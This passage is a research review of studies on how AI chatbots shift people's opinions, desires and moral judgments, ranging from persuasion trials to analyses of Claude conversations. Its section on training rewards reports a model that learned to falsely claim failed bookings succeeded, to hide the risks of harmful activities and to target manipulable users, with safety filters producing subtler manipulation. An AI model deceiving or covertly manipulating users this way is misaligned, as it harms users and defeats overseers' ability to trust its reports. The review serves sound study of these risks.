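Every test also needs a comparison group, because people often change their answers to moral questions without AI influence, as they did in the kidney experiment. The way researchers ask a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran mention a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die.

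### Whether training rewards influence

An objective can give an AI an incentive to influence people, but training may not find the policy that scores best, so the AI may never act on that incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such a policy. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it to earn more thumbs-up ratings in conversations with simulated users, played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

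In one setting the model had to book trips with a tool that kept failing, and users gave it poor ratings if it admitted this. It learned to say that the booking had worked and to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's example of the programmer and the iron atoms, because a user who no longer wants a ticket is easier to satisfy.

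In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it.

When the model played a therapist, Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward it for encouraging bad habits. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The researchers tried adding safety data to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

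The users in these experiments were programs, and the researchers had decided what would please them. Williams and colleagues call the setting with the harmful activities unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit rewards for manipulation, but not how often real users give such rewards.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting every message to a partner. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that they would have disliked a more careful answer, because they weren't offered one.

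The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can supply the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, meaning ones that risked these kinds of distortion, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. So the model didn't reward such answers as strongly as the users' ratings suggest it might, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

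Developers can also deliberately train models to influence people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

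### Opinions

A single conversation with an AI can change someone's opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI persuaders moved people about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

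The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that the conversations worked largely by changing beliefs, though not always making them more accurate. Participants whose persuader made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

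Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In these experiments the researchers chose the topic, whereas an assistant in ordinary use has to wait for a relevant conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began secretly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income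 at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the result by 21 percentage points. The secret persuasion would have moved it by about 1 point, and its true effect could be zero.

One reason is that 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even for those whose chatbot argued its assigned side. The arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less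 willing to keep using it.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller in the long run. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many users had last encountered the secret arguments days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, it would fall to

0.36 × 1.9 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

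This comparison is rough because the issues and the people differed, and the effect of the secret persuasion would probably fade further too.

The near-null result is good evidence that a company can't change many minds about one policy just by adding a discreet instruction. It is weaker evidence about a model trained to persuade, or one with a slight slant on every subject. Researchers could learn more about repeated persuasion from *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks.

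People who write with an AI choose the subject themselves, so a biased assistant can influence their views without having to raise it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people wrote about a debated issue with an assistant that favoured one side. Both the participants' text and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't prevent it. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible explanation is that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, including what they have just written. These experiments concern opinions about particular issues, so they don't show that anyone's standards changed.

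### Desires

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude or a professional fundraiser, or had an unrelated conversation with an AI. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the fundraisers.

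Donating is a real choice, so this is better evidence about desires than a survey answer would be. But the researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves. Many participants may already have wanted to help children and learned from Claude that a small gift could do so. If so, Claude changed their desire to donate only by changing a belief.

Using an AI regularly can also change whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could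 choose both.

| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Members of the non-personal group used ChatGPT just as regularly but barely changed their preferences, so something about personal conversations seems to have caused the change. Most people in every group would still choose a human, however. Participants whose AI validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. But the researchers didn't control how often the AI did this, and people who were already warming to it may have prompted more validation.

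Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had preferred an AI at the start, and 70% said afterwards that they would choose one next time. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share fell from about 62% to 46%. Most of the difference between the groups afterwards therefore came from people who had talked to a stranger and then wanted to talk to a human again.

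The short experiments also suggest why preferences might change. Participants who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. If the same thing happened over the 28 days, people may have learned that an AI was a better means to something they already wanted, such as feeling understood. Or they may have begun to care less about being understood by another person, which would be a change in a final desire. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

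The study is also limited as evidence about AI companions. Participants used a general-purpose chatbot because researchers asked them to, whereas users of companion apps such as Replika choose them and may use them for years. The researchers did not check whether the new preferences lasted beyond day 28 or whether participants actually confided less in their friends.

### Moral judgments and values

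*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI can change people's values in a few minutes. The researchers asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral, non-moral conversations with another chatbot for the other four. They rated all eight acts again immediately and about two weeks later.

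For the 47 people who returned, these were the average ratings when the chatbot argued for leniency:

| | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for strictness with only 26 of these people, and their ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The effects lasted, but there is no good evidence for Teng and colleagues' claim that they grew over the two weeks. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. In the lenient case, subtracting the change in the neutral scenarios leaves a drop of 0.47 points at both the second and third ratings.

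The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. People who happen to give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, which would look like persuasion in both directions. This shift might not show up in the averages for the neutral scenarios, because high and low ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

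If the effect is real, it is a change in moral judgments that lasted at least two weeks. It is less clear that participants' values changed, because they rated the same scenarios they had discussed. Someone persuaded to be lenient about the manager may have come to believe that the relative had hidden talents, while still objecting to favouritism as much as before. Asking about new cases of favouritism would have been a better test. Participants' views on punishment also changed less consistently than their ratings of immorality, which is some evidence against a deep change in standards.

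Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them without finding that person more or less convincing, so it would have been better to ask participants directly whether they noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them.

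Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring values themselves. Their questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory, described people who care about different things and asked participants how similar they were to each one. The 200 American participants read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. After writing advice about each dilemma, they completed a different part of the questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, three groups first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a comparison group read a fixed text written by an AI. The researchers told the AI models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any values.

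After these conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The change was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the comparison group on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This was mainly because people placed more importance on values such as achievement and power; they reported little or no loss of concern for others. The conversations took longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the effect.

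By the third dilemma, the differences from the comparison group had almost disappeared, partly because the comparison group had also moved slightly towards personal interests. Half of the participants finished the session in under 29 minutes, so the effect of the conversations probably lasted only a few minutes.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values from the priorities active during a particular decision, and think the conversations changed only the priorities. This fits Watson's remark that a drug can temporarily colour someone's judgments. A shift that lasts only a few minutes can still matter, since people often consult an AI just before they decide. Someone who accepts the distant job while their priorities have shifted may have to live with that decision for years.

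None of these studies shows that an AI has caused a lasting change in anyone's values. Teng and colleagues found a lasting change in judgments about particular cases, and Rahman and colleagues found a brief change in value priorities. But a lasting change in values may well be possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment, without AI, in which a single 30-minute exercise changed the value priorities people reported for at least four weeks. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with months of ordinary AI use.

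### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments usually involve imaginary cases or other people's problems. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see what people ask about their own lives. To protect privacy, other Claude models read and classified the conversations instead of the researchers. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

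The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. One form is value judgment distortion, in which a conversation leads someone to make value judgments that don't reflect their own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. An AI would distort their judgment if it pressured them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first.

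A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users who handed moral decisions over to the AI. They rated asking Claude "tell me if I'm a good person" as moderate and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A severe risk of distorted value judgments appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000, which would be more than 10,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Personal subjects carried more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

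Many of the risky conversations about values concerned personal conflicts. Users described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude, which had usually heard only one side, sometimes replied with a confident verdict, calling a partner toxic or manipulative or telling the user to leave. Users rarely objected, and some seem to have ended relationships because of these verdicts. But perhaps they would have left anyway, or a friend who heard the same story would have said the same. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

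The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users later expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample. But they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so the true number is probably not zero.

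Their definition compares a person's judgments with that person's values, so it would also miss the most complete kind of change, in which the values themselves change. The cruelty pill would count as a distortion only if the researchers used the values the person had before taking it.

Users' approval doesn't settle the matter either. Among the rated conversations, those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions received far fewer, partly because regret was one of the signs. In the sample of 1.5 million, most users who had taken up a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement still believed it at the end of the conversation, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Like Bob after his conversion, they approved of what the AI had done because of the beliefs it had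 encouraged.
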